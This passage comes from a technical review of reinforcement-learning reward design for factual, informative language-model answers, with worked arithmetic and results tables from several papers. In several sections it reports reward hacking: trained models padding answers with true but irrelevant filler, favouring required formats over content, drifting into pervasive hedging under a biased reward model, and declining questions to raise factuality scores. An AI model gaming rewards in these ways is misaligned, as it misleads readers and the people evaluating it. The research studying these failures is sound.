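Adding 1 to the denominator reverses the order of the two answers here, because it lowers the short answer's score by a quarter and the long one's by only a thirteenth. The gap stays tiny until the detail term has a substantial weight. Because of the logarithm, each extra true claim adds less reward than the one before, so going from 3 to 10 adds about as much as going from 10 to 29.

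### When one false claim forfeits the reward

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter reward, which was 1 if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise. Adding a claim can never raise this reward, but can reduce it to 0. If each claim is 95% likely to be true, independently of the others, an answer with six claims has a 74% chance of containing no errors, and an answer with fourteen has a 49% chance.

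The reward included a penalty of up to 0.2 for lack of detail. A detailed answer therefore earned more than a bare one only if its chance of containing no errors was less than 20 percentage points lower. At 95% accuracy per claim, an answer with fourteen claims is 25 points less likely to be error-free than one with six, so the shorter answer earns more. At 98%, the gap is 13 points, so the longer answer earns more. A penalty of this size therefore encourages detail only in models that already make few mistakes.

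The models they trained made many mistakes at first, and their answers became much shorter:

| Model and test | Claims per answer | Claims that were true | Answers with no false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, questions about a supplied document | 14.2 to 6.2 | 85.2% to 95.4% | 35.0% to 82.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge (LongFact) | 22.6 to 11.2 | 89.9% to 96.2% | 38.0% to 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies (FActScore) | 16.6 to 5.2 | 28.7% to 52.2% | 5.0% to 44.0% |

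In the first row, the average answer went from about 12 true claims and 2 false ones to 6 true and 0.3 false. Training removed more than three true claims for every false one. Part of the change in the biographies came from refusals. Qwen3-4B learned to decline about 30% of those questions, and the test counts an answer without claims as correct. Wang and colleagues tried three ways to make the answers longer again, but each had drawbacks.

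### Rewarding detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several combinations of their three terms. The results below are averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | True claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
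| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone didn't make the answers less detailed. This makes sense because precision rises whenever the model adds a claim that is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer. Fewer than half of the original model's claims were true, so it could raise its precision by adding safe statements as well as by deleting doubtful ones, whereas under the all-or-nothing reward only deleting helps.

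Many of the additions didn't help the reader. With the precision reward, the win rate fell to 43.5%, and some of the facts had little to do with the question. The detail term increased both precision and the number of true claims, but the win rate dropped to 36.9% because the model added more general statements. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, admitted it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

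The relevance term raised the win rate back above 50%. With μ = 0.1, winning the comparison is worth about as much as 10 percentage points of precision. The last row shows that a larger detail term brought the problem back despite the relevance term. Chen and colleagues chose precision plus relevance for their main model, so its reward has no separate term for detail. The judge used in training was a much smaller model than the one used in the final test, which makes it less likely that the trained model had only learned one judge's preferences. But no people rated the answers.

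### Padding with true but irrelevant claims

Suppose the model adds nine true statements about lawyers in general to the three safe claims in the biography. The padded answer has twelve claims, all true, but contains no more information about the woman.

| Reward | Padded answer | Specific answer | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of true claims | 1.000 | 0.833 | −0.167 |
| *F*/(*T* + 1) | 0.923 | 0.769 | −0.154 |
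| *F*/(*T* + 1) + 0.1 ln(1 + *F*) | 1.180 | 1.009 | −0.171 |

The detail term gave the specific answer a gap of +0.120 over the short safe answer, but padding the safe answer changes the gap to −0.171. Increasing the term's weight makes the gap more negative, because the padded answer contains more true claims. A relevance bonus of 0.1 doesn't close the gap either, even if the specific answer always wins its comparison and the padded one always loses. If the reward counts true claims, a model can earn the reward for detail without telling the reader anything new, so how the reward measures informativeness matters as much as the size of the gap it creates.

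*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports answers of this kind from a model retrained with Chen and colleagues' method, which the paper calls FactGRPO. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The precision term for this answer was 0.93, which requires at least 13 supported claims. An answer that only admitted ignorance would have scored 0 because it contained no claims. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84.

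These examples come from a first run that left out the relevance term. In a second run with the full reward, answers with more of these filler claims still scored higher. The relevance term added only about 0.03 to the average reward, because the judge preferred the trained model's answer about a third of the time and each win added 0.1.

This is good evidence that the reward gives credit for padding, but weaker evidence that the retraining taught the model to pad. Filler claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies and in up to 46% of those from other methods that gave long answers. Removing irrelevant claims lowered FactGRPO's precision by 4 percentage points on biographies and 15 on general factual questions, compared with 7 and 13 points for the untrained model. The retraining also ran for only about a tenth of the original steps, and the average reward hardly rose. The falling win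 rates in the original experiments are better evidence that longer training can teach a model to pad.

Repeating a claim can have the same effect as adding an irrelevant one. In one biography, the claim checker twice counted the statement that a woman was a community leader. In another, it counted bare song titles as supported claims.

### Rewards for brevity or format

Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods for making models more factual, and none of the published results held up in full. They also applied all five methods to the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared the results. None produced a substantial improvement. The results for biographies were:

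| Method | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Precision | Precision after removing irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH has the highest precision because its answers contain almost no information. Its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. The main cause was the first stage of training, in which the model imitated short quiz answers, since the length was already 3 words when reinforcement learning began. The reward used in reinforcement learning did nothing to reverse the change because it gave credit for any answer that appeared within the correct one.

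How a test treats answers without claims can greatly change the result. On general factual questions, FAITH's precision was 10% when these answers counted as 0 and 78% when the test left them out. In the all-or-nothing experiments, answers without claims counted as fully correct.

KnowRL's reward was also designed for short questions. It combined a format check, a judge's verdict and a comparison with Wikipedia. On longer tasks, the model never produced the expected format, and the comparison needed the titles of Wikipedia pages, which the questions didn't supply. Only the judge's verdict could distinguish a good answer from a bad one. The trained model made more claims than the untrained one, and fewer of them were true.

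A reward can also give format more weight than content. FactGRPO's reward gives at least 0 to any answer in the required format and −1 to any other answer, so even the worst answer in that format scores higher than the best answer outside it. When Amatya and colleagues scored every method's answers with every method's reward, FactGRPO's model came first under its own reward only because the other models' answers lacked the required format.

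These comparisons don't show that the published gains were false, because Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, with smaller budgets than the original papers, and sometimes had to replace parts that the developers hadn't released. The table also probably overstates the amount of filler. Two of the researchers checked a sample of claims by hand, and where they agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of the automatic judgments that a claim was irrelevant.

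### Listing what an answer should cover

A reward can instead be based on the information that a good answer to each question should contain. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two language models each write a checklist of required and optional points for every question, and a third merge the lists. An answer earns up to 0.8 for covering the required points. It can earn the remaining 0.2 for optional points only if it covers every required one.

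They compared five rewards on Qwen3-4B. *G* is 1 if the evidence supports every factual sentence and 0 otherwise, *C* is the checklist score, and *F* is the number of supported sentences. A "win" means that a judge preferred the answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Coverage without closed-book biographies | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
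| None (untrained) | 21% | 46% | 48% | 16.0 |
| *G* | 41% | 33% | 43% | 11.7 |
| *G* + 0.1 ln(1 + *F*) + 0.1 win | 31% | 42% | 55% | 19.9 |
| 0.5*G* + 0.5*C* | 26% | 48% | 63% | 23.0 |
| 0.5*G* + 0.4*C* + 0.1 win | 27% | 50% | 65% | 24.9 |
| *C* | 10% | 55% | 71% | 36.0 |

Rewarding only full support made the answers safer but less complete, while rewarding only coverage made them more complete but less safe. The sizes of the reward terms help explain the results in between. In the third row, doubling the number of supported sentences from 8 to 16 adds 0.064 to the reward, while a single unsupported sentence subtracts 1. The longer answer therefore has a higher expected reward only if it raises the risk of an unsupported sentence by less than 6.4 percentage points. In the fourth row, going from half of the required points to all of them adds 0.2 and an unsupported sentence subtracts 0.5,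 so the limit on added risk rises to 40 percentage points.

The fourth column is an average calculated from the paper's results for each test, excluding the one in which models write biographies from memory. That test is left out because coverage there fell from 39% to 5% or less under every reward, including the one for coverage alone. Without it, full support still has the lowest coverage, but the loss is much smaller, and the reward for counting supported sentences does better than the untrained model instead of worse. *From Refuse to Richness* concludes that generic rewards for detail add little coverage, but for Qwen3-4B this conclusion depends heavily on the biography test. The third row replaces the precision term in Chen and colleagues' reward with the all-or-nothing *G*, so it doesn't directly test the reward they designed.

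Results from a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, support checklists more clearly. The two rewards without a checklist raised the share of fully supported answers from 21% to about 50%, but lowered coverage from 36% to between 16% and 22%. The equal mix of *G* and *C* also raised the share of fully supported answers to 50%, and it raised coverage to 46%. In early runs with *G* alone, the answers shrank so quickly that the team had to penalize very short ones.

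The choice of reward also affected tasks where factual accuracy matters little. On creative writing prompts, Qwen3-4B's win rate against a fixed competitor was 21% before training, 11% after training with *G* alone and 38% after training with *C* alone. Training with all three terms combined gave 29%, and this was the only reward that improved both factual support and performance on unfamiliar tasks for both models.

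*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off in training that used checklists of facts the model could already state correctly. Rewarding only truthfulness raised precision on a test based on Wikipedia from 43.5% to 72.4%, but cut the detail score from 0.661 to 0.369. On two other tests, a judge preferred the resulting answers to the original model's only 36.8% and 15.3% of the time. The best mix, which weighted truthfulness and the checklist equally, raised precision to 55.2% and the detail score to 0.681.

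The same experiments give some support for counting claims. With a different starting model, rewarding precision alone gave a win rate of 29.6% on LongFact. Adding a term for the number of claims raised it to 70.3%, and the checklist method reached 79.3%. Counting can therefore work well when answers would otherwise be too short. Chen and colleagues' results are less favourable because their models were already adding claims without such a term.

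### Padding a checklist

A model rewarded for covering the points on a checklist can still add everything that might match one of them. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with a reward for the weighted share of checklist points covered. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the answers became almost four times as long. The share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%, and a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 3.1% of the time.

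Adding "every part is necessary" and "every claim is correct" to each checklist raised the win rate to only 4.3%. Such items carry little weight compared with all the items that reward more content.

Their alternative, FORK, checks each sentence of the answer. Every checklist point has one unit of credit, which all the sentences that address it share. If three sentences make the same point, each gets a third, so repeating it earns nothing extra. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit passes a threshold. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and the reward combines it with coverage:

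reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

Suppose the checklist for the lawyer's biography has fifteen equally important points, and each claim is one sentence. The ten true claims in the specific answer cover ten points, and the three safe claims cover three.

| Answer | Precision | Coverage | FORK reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three safe claims | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Three safe claims and nine irrelevant ones | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
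| Twelve specific claims, ten true | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Padding now lowers the reward, and the specific answer's reward is at least 0.41 higher than that of either uninformative answer. With this formula, a high value for one part can't make up for a very low value for the other. A simple average would give the safe answer 0.60 and shrink the gap to 0.15. In training, coverage was 26.2% with the simple average and 32.5% with FORK.

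FORK's answers were about 45% longer than the original model's and won 68.0% of the comparisons. Their coverage was only 3 points below that of the model trained on coverage alone. But the method depends on a language model to decide which sentences address which points. The checklist also has to include what readers want to know, because a true and useful sentence that matches no point on it counts as padding.

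## Reward models that separate answers too little or for the wrong reason

With a checklist or a count of true claims, a designer can see what earns reward. A learned reward model gives each answer a single score, and nobody sets the gap between its scores for an informative answer and a hedge. That gap may be too small to change the behavior of the model being trained. Scores may also differ for reasons unrelated to quality, and training responds to those differences too.

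### The gap needed to overcome the original model's habits

An informative answer that the reference policy rarely gives needs a larger gap, because the KL penalty favours the model's original habits. For one prompt, the objective is

expected reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the trained model gives answer *y*, and π₀(*y*) the probability under the reference policy. Adding a little probability to *y* changes the objective, per unit of probability, by

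reward(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) − β

At the best policy, moving probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective, so this quantity must be the same for every answer. Setting it equal for answers *a* and *b* and rearranging gives

π(*a*)/π(*b*) = π₀(*a*)/π₀(*b*) × e^((reward(*a*) − reward(*b*))/β)

If an informative answer starts out *n* times rarer than the hedge, it becomes equally likely when the reward gap is β ln *n*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation.

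| How much rarer the informative answer starts | Gap to draw level, β = 0.01 | Gap to draw level, β = 0.05 | Gap to become ten times likelier, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 100 times | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 times | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

With β at 0.05, each tenfold increase in rarity raises the required gap by about 0.12. In the tariff example, the 60% forecast beat the base rate by 0.109 on the Brier scale. A gap of that size would multiply the forecast's odds by about 9, so a forecast that started 100 times rarer than the base rate would still be about 11 times rarer after training.

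The same formula also applies to kinds of answers. A hedge may have a few stock wordings, while an informative answer could be worded in thousands of ways, each with a tiny probability. If all the informative versions get the same reward, training multiplies each one's probability, and therefore their combined probability, by the same factor, so the required gap depends on how rare informative answers are as a group.

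Lowering β reduces the required gap proportionally, but it also strengthens the effect of every other difference in reward, including mistaken ones. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small enough, any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the reference policy. The model then tends to concentrate on a few high-scoring answers and lose much of its original variety.

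### How reward variance limits the speed of learning

The formula describes where training would end if it ran long enough. Razin and colleagues studied how long it takes to get there. They found that the speed depends on reward variance, which measures how widely rewards spread over the answers the current policy is likely to give. It equals half the average squared difference in reward between two randomly chosen answers. If a share *p* of the answers is informative, the rest are hedges, and the two kinds differ only by a gap *g*, then

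reward variance = *p*(1 − *p*)*g*²

The variance is therefore small if the gap is small, but also if the model rarely gives informative answers.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least a constant times

(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the strength of the penalty, the maximum length of an answer and how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. When all likely answers earn nearly the same reward, shifting probability between them hardly changes the expected reward, so the training algorithm has almost no slope to follow. The proof also shows that the slope can't steepen quickly once training starts.

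A gap ten times smaller reduces the variance by a factor of 100, which raises this minimum time by a factor of about 4.6. The actual slowdown can be much worse. The table shows this for a model with only two possible answers and a separate adjustable parameter for each, trained without a penalty or sampling noise. It lists how long the model takes to reach the point where it gives the informative answer half the time, relative to the first row.

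| Gap | Initial share of informative answers | Reward variance | Increase in the minimum time | Increase in the actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.0009 | 4.6 times | 10 times |
| 1.0 | 1% | 0.0099 | 2.1 times | 8.1 times |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.0001 | 9.7 times | 81 times |

A gap that is large enough in principle can thus have little effect before training stops.

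### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model that gives every informative answer 0.501 and every hedge 0.500 ranks them perfectly, even though the gap is only 0.001.

Razin and colleagues prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. Their inaccurate model gives a high score to one good answer and ranks all the others backwards. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy would be at most 0.2%. Training is still fast because the good answer is strongly rewarded, provided the original model already gives that answer often enough. This proof covers a simplified model with a separate parameter for every complete answer, but the bound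 on training time also applies to ordinary language models.

Razin and colleagues ran the experiments on the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used scores from ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the "true" reward in place of human judgment. They trained five new reward models to imitate ArmoRM, varying the share of training prompts that came with Pythia's own answers instead of answers from an existing dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. They then put all the rewards on a common scale.

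| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

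The squeezed reward improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imitations raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. After one pass, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

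These correlations come from at most seven rewards, and the squeezed one was designed to combine high accuracy with low variance. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with improvement. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because the true reward levels off sooner under an inaccurate reward model and may then fall.

A second experiment used publicly available reward models. The scores from one of them, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every language model tested and rose the most during training. But RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate, so the higher scores didn't bring a higher true reward. The best reward model also differed between language models. A reward model may separate one language model's likely answers but give another's almost identical scores.

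Multiplying all the scores by ten would make every gap ten times as large and the variance 100 times as large. But it would also amplify the noise in estimating the direction of improvement from a few sampled answers, and rescaling didn't change the results in preliminary experiments. Razin and colleagues instead suggest training reward models to leave a wider margin between better and worse answers, as Meta did in 2023 for its Llama 2 models.

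### Generic reasoning when rewards barely differ

When reward differences are small, other parts of the objective can determine most of each training update. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, measured this in models trained to solve puzzles, navigate grids and answer mathematics questions. Each update combined contributions from the task reward and two other terms, a penalty for leaving the reference policy and a bonus for varied output. The researchers sorted the prompts into six groups by reward variance. The task reward's contribution grew steadily with the variance, while that of the other two terms was about the same in every group. On prompts with little variance, the updates came mostly from the two terms that don't depend on the task.

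Training of this kind led to what the researchers call template collapse, in which a model's reasoning varies in wording but would fit almost any prompt. To detect it, they took a piece of reasoning and calculated which prompt in the batch made it most probable. If the reasoning is completely generic, this method identifies the right prompt no more often than chance, or 1.6% of the time with 64 prompts. The method's accuracy fell before the models' success rate did, so it could serve as an early warning. Its correlation with success across runs was modest, at most 0.39, but the usual measure of variety correlated slightly negatively with success.

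As a remedy, Wang and colleagues ranked the prompts in each batch by reward variance and trained only on the top prompts that together made up a chosen share of the total variance, such as 90%. With the training method PPO, this raised the best average success rate on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. Most of the gain came from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, where success rose from 12.9% to 28.9%. With GRPO, the average rose from 67.5% to 71.2%, although one of the four tasks got worse.

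Selecting prompts in this way doesn't create a reward gap when none of the sampled answers are informative. If 1% of answers are informative and the algorithm samples 16 per prompt, 85% of the groups will contain no informative answers. If the answers in one of those groups all earn the same reward, the filter discards the prompt.

High variance can also be misleading. In FrozenLake, a game where a player crosses slippery ice, Wang and colleagues made moves more likely to go in a random direction. Filtering helped when up to half of the movement was random, but its advantage disappeared at 80% and above, where much of the variance came from luck rather than better decisions.

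### Differences between equally good answers

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, object more broadly to using reward variance as a guide. They argue that variance helps training when it comes from differences in quality, but harms it when equally good answers get different scores. A model can then learn to produce the kinds of answers that score higher, even though they are no better.

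They replace accuracy with two measures:

- Discriminative ability is the probability that a better answer scores higher than a worse one by more than a chosen tolerance.
- Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers have scores within that tolerance of each other.

The example request is "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Six of the eight answers compared are correct, since the tournament has singles and doubles events. The table gives the scores that two widely used reward models, Skywork V1 and ArmoRM, assign to seven answers. The two models use different scales.

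| Answer | Correct? | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes, men's singles | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes, women's doubles | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes, women's doubles | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes, men's doubles | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Robert Farah | Yes, men's doubles | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 | 0.031 |

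Skywork V1 scores the answers Strýcová and Hsieh 6.5 points apart, although the two won the same title as partners. Djokovic scores 18 points more than Farah, although both answers are correct, and Farah scores half a point less than Sock, which is incorrect. Training on these scores would strongly reward a model for switching from Farah to Djokovic and slightly penalize it for correcting Sock to Farah. Viswanathan and colleagues report a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity of 25% for Skywork V1 with a tolerance of 3 points, and 58% and 19% for ArmoRM with a tolerance of 0.008.

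A reward model can rank every unequal pair correctly and still give different scores to equally good answers. In one mathematical model, a good answer scores one point more than a bad one on average, and features unrelated to quality shift each score by up to half a point in either direction. Every good answer still scores higher than every bad one, but two equally good answers almost never get the same score. Widening the tolerance, the largest gap that counts as a tie, catches more of these equal pairs but also hides some real differences. At the best compromise, a tolerance of two-thirds of a point, the reward model separates 78% of unequal pairs (its discriminative ability) and treats 89% of equal pairs as ties (its specificity).

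In this model, reward variance can also be high for reasons unrelated to quality. If the errors are spread evenly over their range, they contribute 1/12, or 0.083, to the variance. The difference between good and bad answers contributes *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of good answers. When half the answers are good, that is 0.25, so errors make up a quarter of the total variance. When only 1% are good, it is 0.0099, and the same reward model's errors make up 89% of the total. Errors therefore matter most at the start of training, if informative answers are still rare.

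### A reward model with a taste for hedging

Viswanathan and colleagues tested the danger of rewarding answers for the wrong reason by building a reward model that slightly favoured noncommittal language. They collected answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to instructions that a program can check. In most of the training pairs, one answer followed the instruction and the other didn't. In the rest, the two answers were equally correct or incorrect, but the preferred one contained words such as "possibly" and "maybe". These hedging pairs made up 10% of the data in one version and 20% in another.

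With 20% hedging pairs, the language model's success at following instructions rose at first, then fell as hedging words became more common. When given a riddle about a place that is easy to get into but hard to leave, the model answered after 64 training steps that it was "a casino possibly a nightclub but likely a casino", and by step 112 it was adding "possibly" throughout its explanation. Training with 10% hedging pairs also lowered performance, but less.

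Hedging can come to dominate despite its small share of the data because the model can add "possibly" to any answer, right or wrong, and earn the reward for hedging, whereas it must solve the task to earn the reward for correctness, which it can't always do. Here the researchers put the preference for hedging into the data deliberately, while the Wimbledon scores show a similar problem arising by accident.

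### Grouping scores that are close together

To fix this, they give answers with similar scores the same reward. The reward model scores each answer four times, each time with a random 2% of its internal units switched off. They use the variation among the four scores to estimate how uncertain the model is about that answer. They then use the scores and uncertainties to calculate the probability that two answers differ by less than a chosen margin. They group answers together only if this probability is high enough for every pair in the group. Finally, they replace each answer's score with its group's rank.

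For the Skywork reward models, the margin is 10 points and the required probability is 80%. Suppose two answers have scores 6 points apart, each with a standard deviation of 3. The difference then has a standard deviation of about 4.2, and the probability that it lies within the margin is 83%, so the answers can share a group. If the scores were 8 points apart, the probability would be 68% and the answers would stay separate.

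Greater uncertainty makes grouping less likely under this rule. Two answers can share a group only if their estimated difference is below 10 points, and uncertainty lowers the probability that the true difference is that small. In practice, the method works much like a fixed tolerance, except that the tolerance shrinks when the reward model's scores are more uncertain. This may be why using 3 or 12 repeated scores instead of 4 made almost no difference to the results.

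The method also removes some useful gaps. If the uncertainty were negligible, a margin of 10 points would put Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in one group, and Cabal and Farah in another with the two wrong answers. A model would then earn no extra reward for naming Farah instead of Sock. Similarly, an informative answer that scores 8 points more than a hedge could lose its whole advantage.

Viswanathan and colleagues measured this trade-off on questions with several equally good answers, with a tolerance of 10% of each question's spread in scores.

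| Reward model | Discriminative ability, original scores | Discriminative ability, grouped | Specificity, original scores | Specificity, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

The average of the two measures improved for every reward model. But on a stricter test, which requires every correct answer to a question to score higher than every incorrect one, grouping lowered Skywork V1's success rate from 99.0% to 74.5% and GRM's from 83.3% to 35.3%.

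In the hedging experiment, training with the grouped rewards limited the growth of hedging while preserving performance on the main task. The answer to the riddle settled on a plain "I am a Casino", followed by an explanation with some mild hedging. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%.

Viswanathan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the four public reward models, using two penalty strengths and three random seeds each. They compared original and grouped scores on instruction following and two mathematics tests, making 24 comparisons. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 and not significantly worse in any.

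The individual results are less uniform. On the harder mathematics test, the untrained model scored 47.2%. With GRM and a weak penalty (β = 0.01), training on the original scores lowered this to 39.5%, while training on the grouped scores lowered it only to 45.9%. With a stronger penalty (β = 0.05), the results were 48.5% and 49.0%, so the penalty alone prevented most of the damage. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, the average was 51.6% for the original scores and 33.4% for the grouped ones. One of the three grouped runs broke down and answered the examples in the prompt instead of the question. This widened the spread between runs so much that the difference didn't count as significant, so with three runs per setting, a finding of "not significantly worse" is only weak evidence that the grouped scores do no harm.

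### How standardisation hides the size of a gap

The training algorithm can give informative answers the same advantage whether the reward gap is small or large. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers, seven hedges with the same reward and one informative answer whose reward is higher by *g*. The group's mean is *g*/8 above the hedges' reward, so the informative answer is 7*g*/8 above the mean. GRPO divides this difference by the group's standard deviation, which is about 0.33*g*. The *g* cancels, so the informative answer's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, whatever the size of the gap.

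The division affects noise in the same way. In the last column below, every score also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Gap | Advantage without standardisation | Advantage with standardisation | Chance that the informative answer outscores the hedges' average, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 2.65 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 0.088 | 2.65 | 83% |
| 1.0 | 0.875 | 2.65 | nearly 100% |

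If all eight answers are equally good and their scores differ only by noise, standardisation scales the noise up to the size of a real difference. The update is then about as large as one based on a clear gap, but its direction is random. Errors in the preference labels used to train a reward model can also make equally good answers score differently. Bereket and Leskovec showed that, for probability forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation also encourages overconfidence.

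Standardisation also changes the gap needed to overcome the reference policy. At β = 0.05, an informative answer 100 times rarer than the hedge needs a standardised gap of about 0.23. Without noise, the standardised gap between the two kinds of answers is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of informative ones. This is always at least 2, so any positive raw gap would be enough, as long as both kinds of answers appear in the same group. With noise, standardisation divides a small raw gap by roughly the noise's standard deviation, so the informative answer needs a raw gap of about 0.23 times that standard deviation.

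*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of three answers with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and three others with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Standardisation subtracts each group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so both groups end up with advantages of about −1.22, 0 and +1.22. In a comparison on graded rewards for open-ended tasks, training improved faster and reached higher rewards without dividing by the standard deviation.

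A side reward meant to be small can grow in the same way. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines agents that earn a small bonus for predicting what they will observe next. If the main reward is the same throughout a group, only the bonus varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight the designer gave it. The software in this study compared up to 200 steps at once. In a group of that size, a single step's advantage can reach √199, or about 14, and the measured values reached 5 to 9.

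The hedging experiment also used GRPO, so this effect may have contributed to its results. When all eight answers follow an instruction correctly, the differences in reward come from style. Standardisation then enlarges a slightly higher reward for "possibly" until it affects training as much as correctness does on other prompts.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces the main difference between three popular algorithms to how they treat the standard deviation. GRPO divides by it. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the average, which preserves the size of each gap. DAPO filters out groups in which all the rewards are equal, but it keeps a group whether the gap is 0.01 or 1.

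Removing the division can make results worse. When a program marks each answer as right or wrong, even one success among eight answers may justify a strong update. In tests by Wang and colleagues on FrozenLake, where the reward is either 0 or 1, GRPO reached a success rate of 70.9% and Dr. GRPO reached 23.2%. On Sokoban, which has graded rewards, both reached 12.1%.

Standardisation can also change the result of training. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculates how training with a bonus for variety would divide a model's output between two answers. Dividing by the standard deviation shifted the final split by up to 19 percentage points, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model came within about one point of the predicted split.

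### Lowering the reward for the common answer

Another way to widen the gap is to reduce the reward for answers that resemble most of the others. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply each answer's quality score by the share of other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning. They also leave out standardisation because it amplifies the noise in detailed reward scores.

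Suppose six of eight answers give the same hedge and two give different specific recommendations, and the reward model scores all eight at 0.8. Each hedge differs from two of the seven other answers, so its reward falls to 0.23. Each specific answer differs from all seven and keeps its 0.8. The method has created a gap of 0.57 between answers that the reward model scored equally. This gap is larger when specific answers are rarer, which is also when the reference policy makes them harder to learn.

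In one test, the prompt asked for a single shop at which to start looking for a leather wallet. Before training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered "Amazon" four times out of four. Afterwards it recommended specialist sellers and gave reasons for each. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Li and colleagues compared the method with ordinary GRPO:

| Training | Win rate on general requests | Distinct answers per prompt |
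|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
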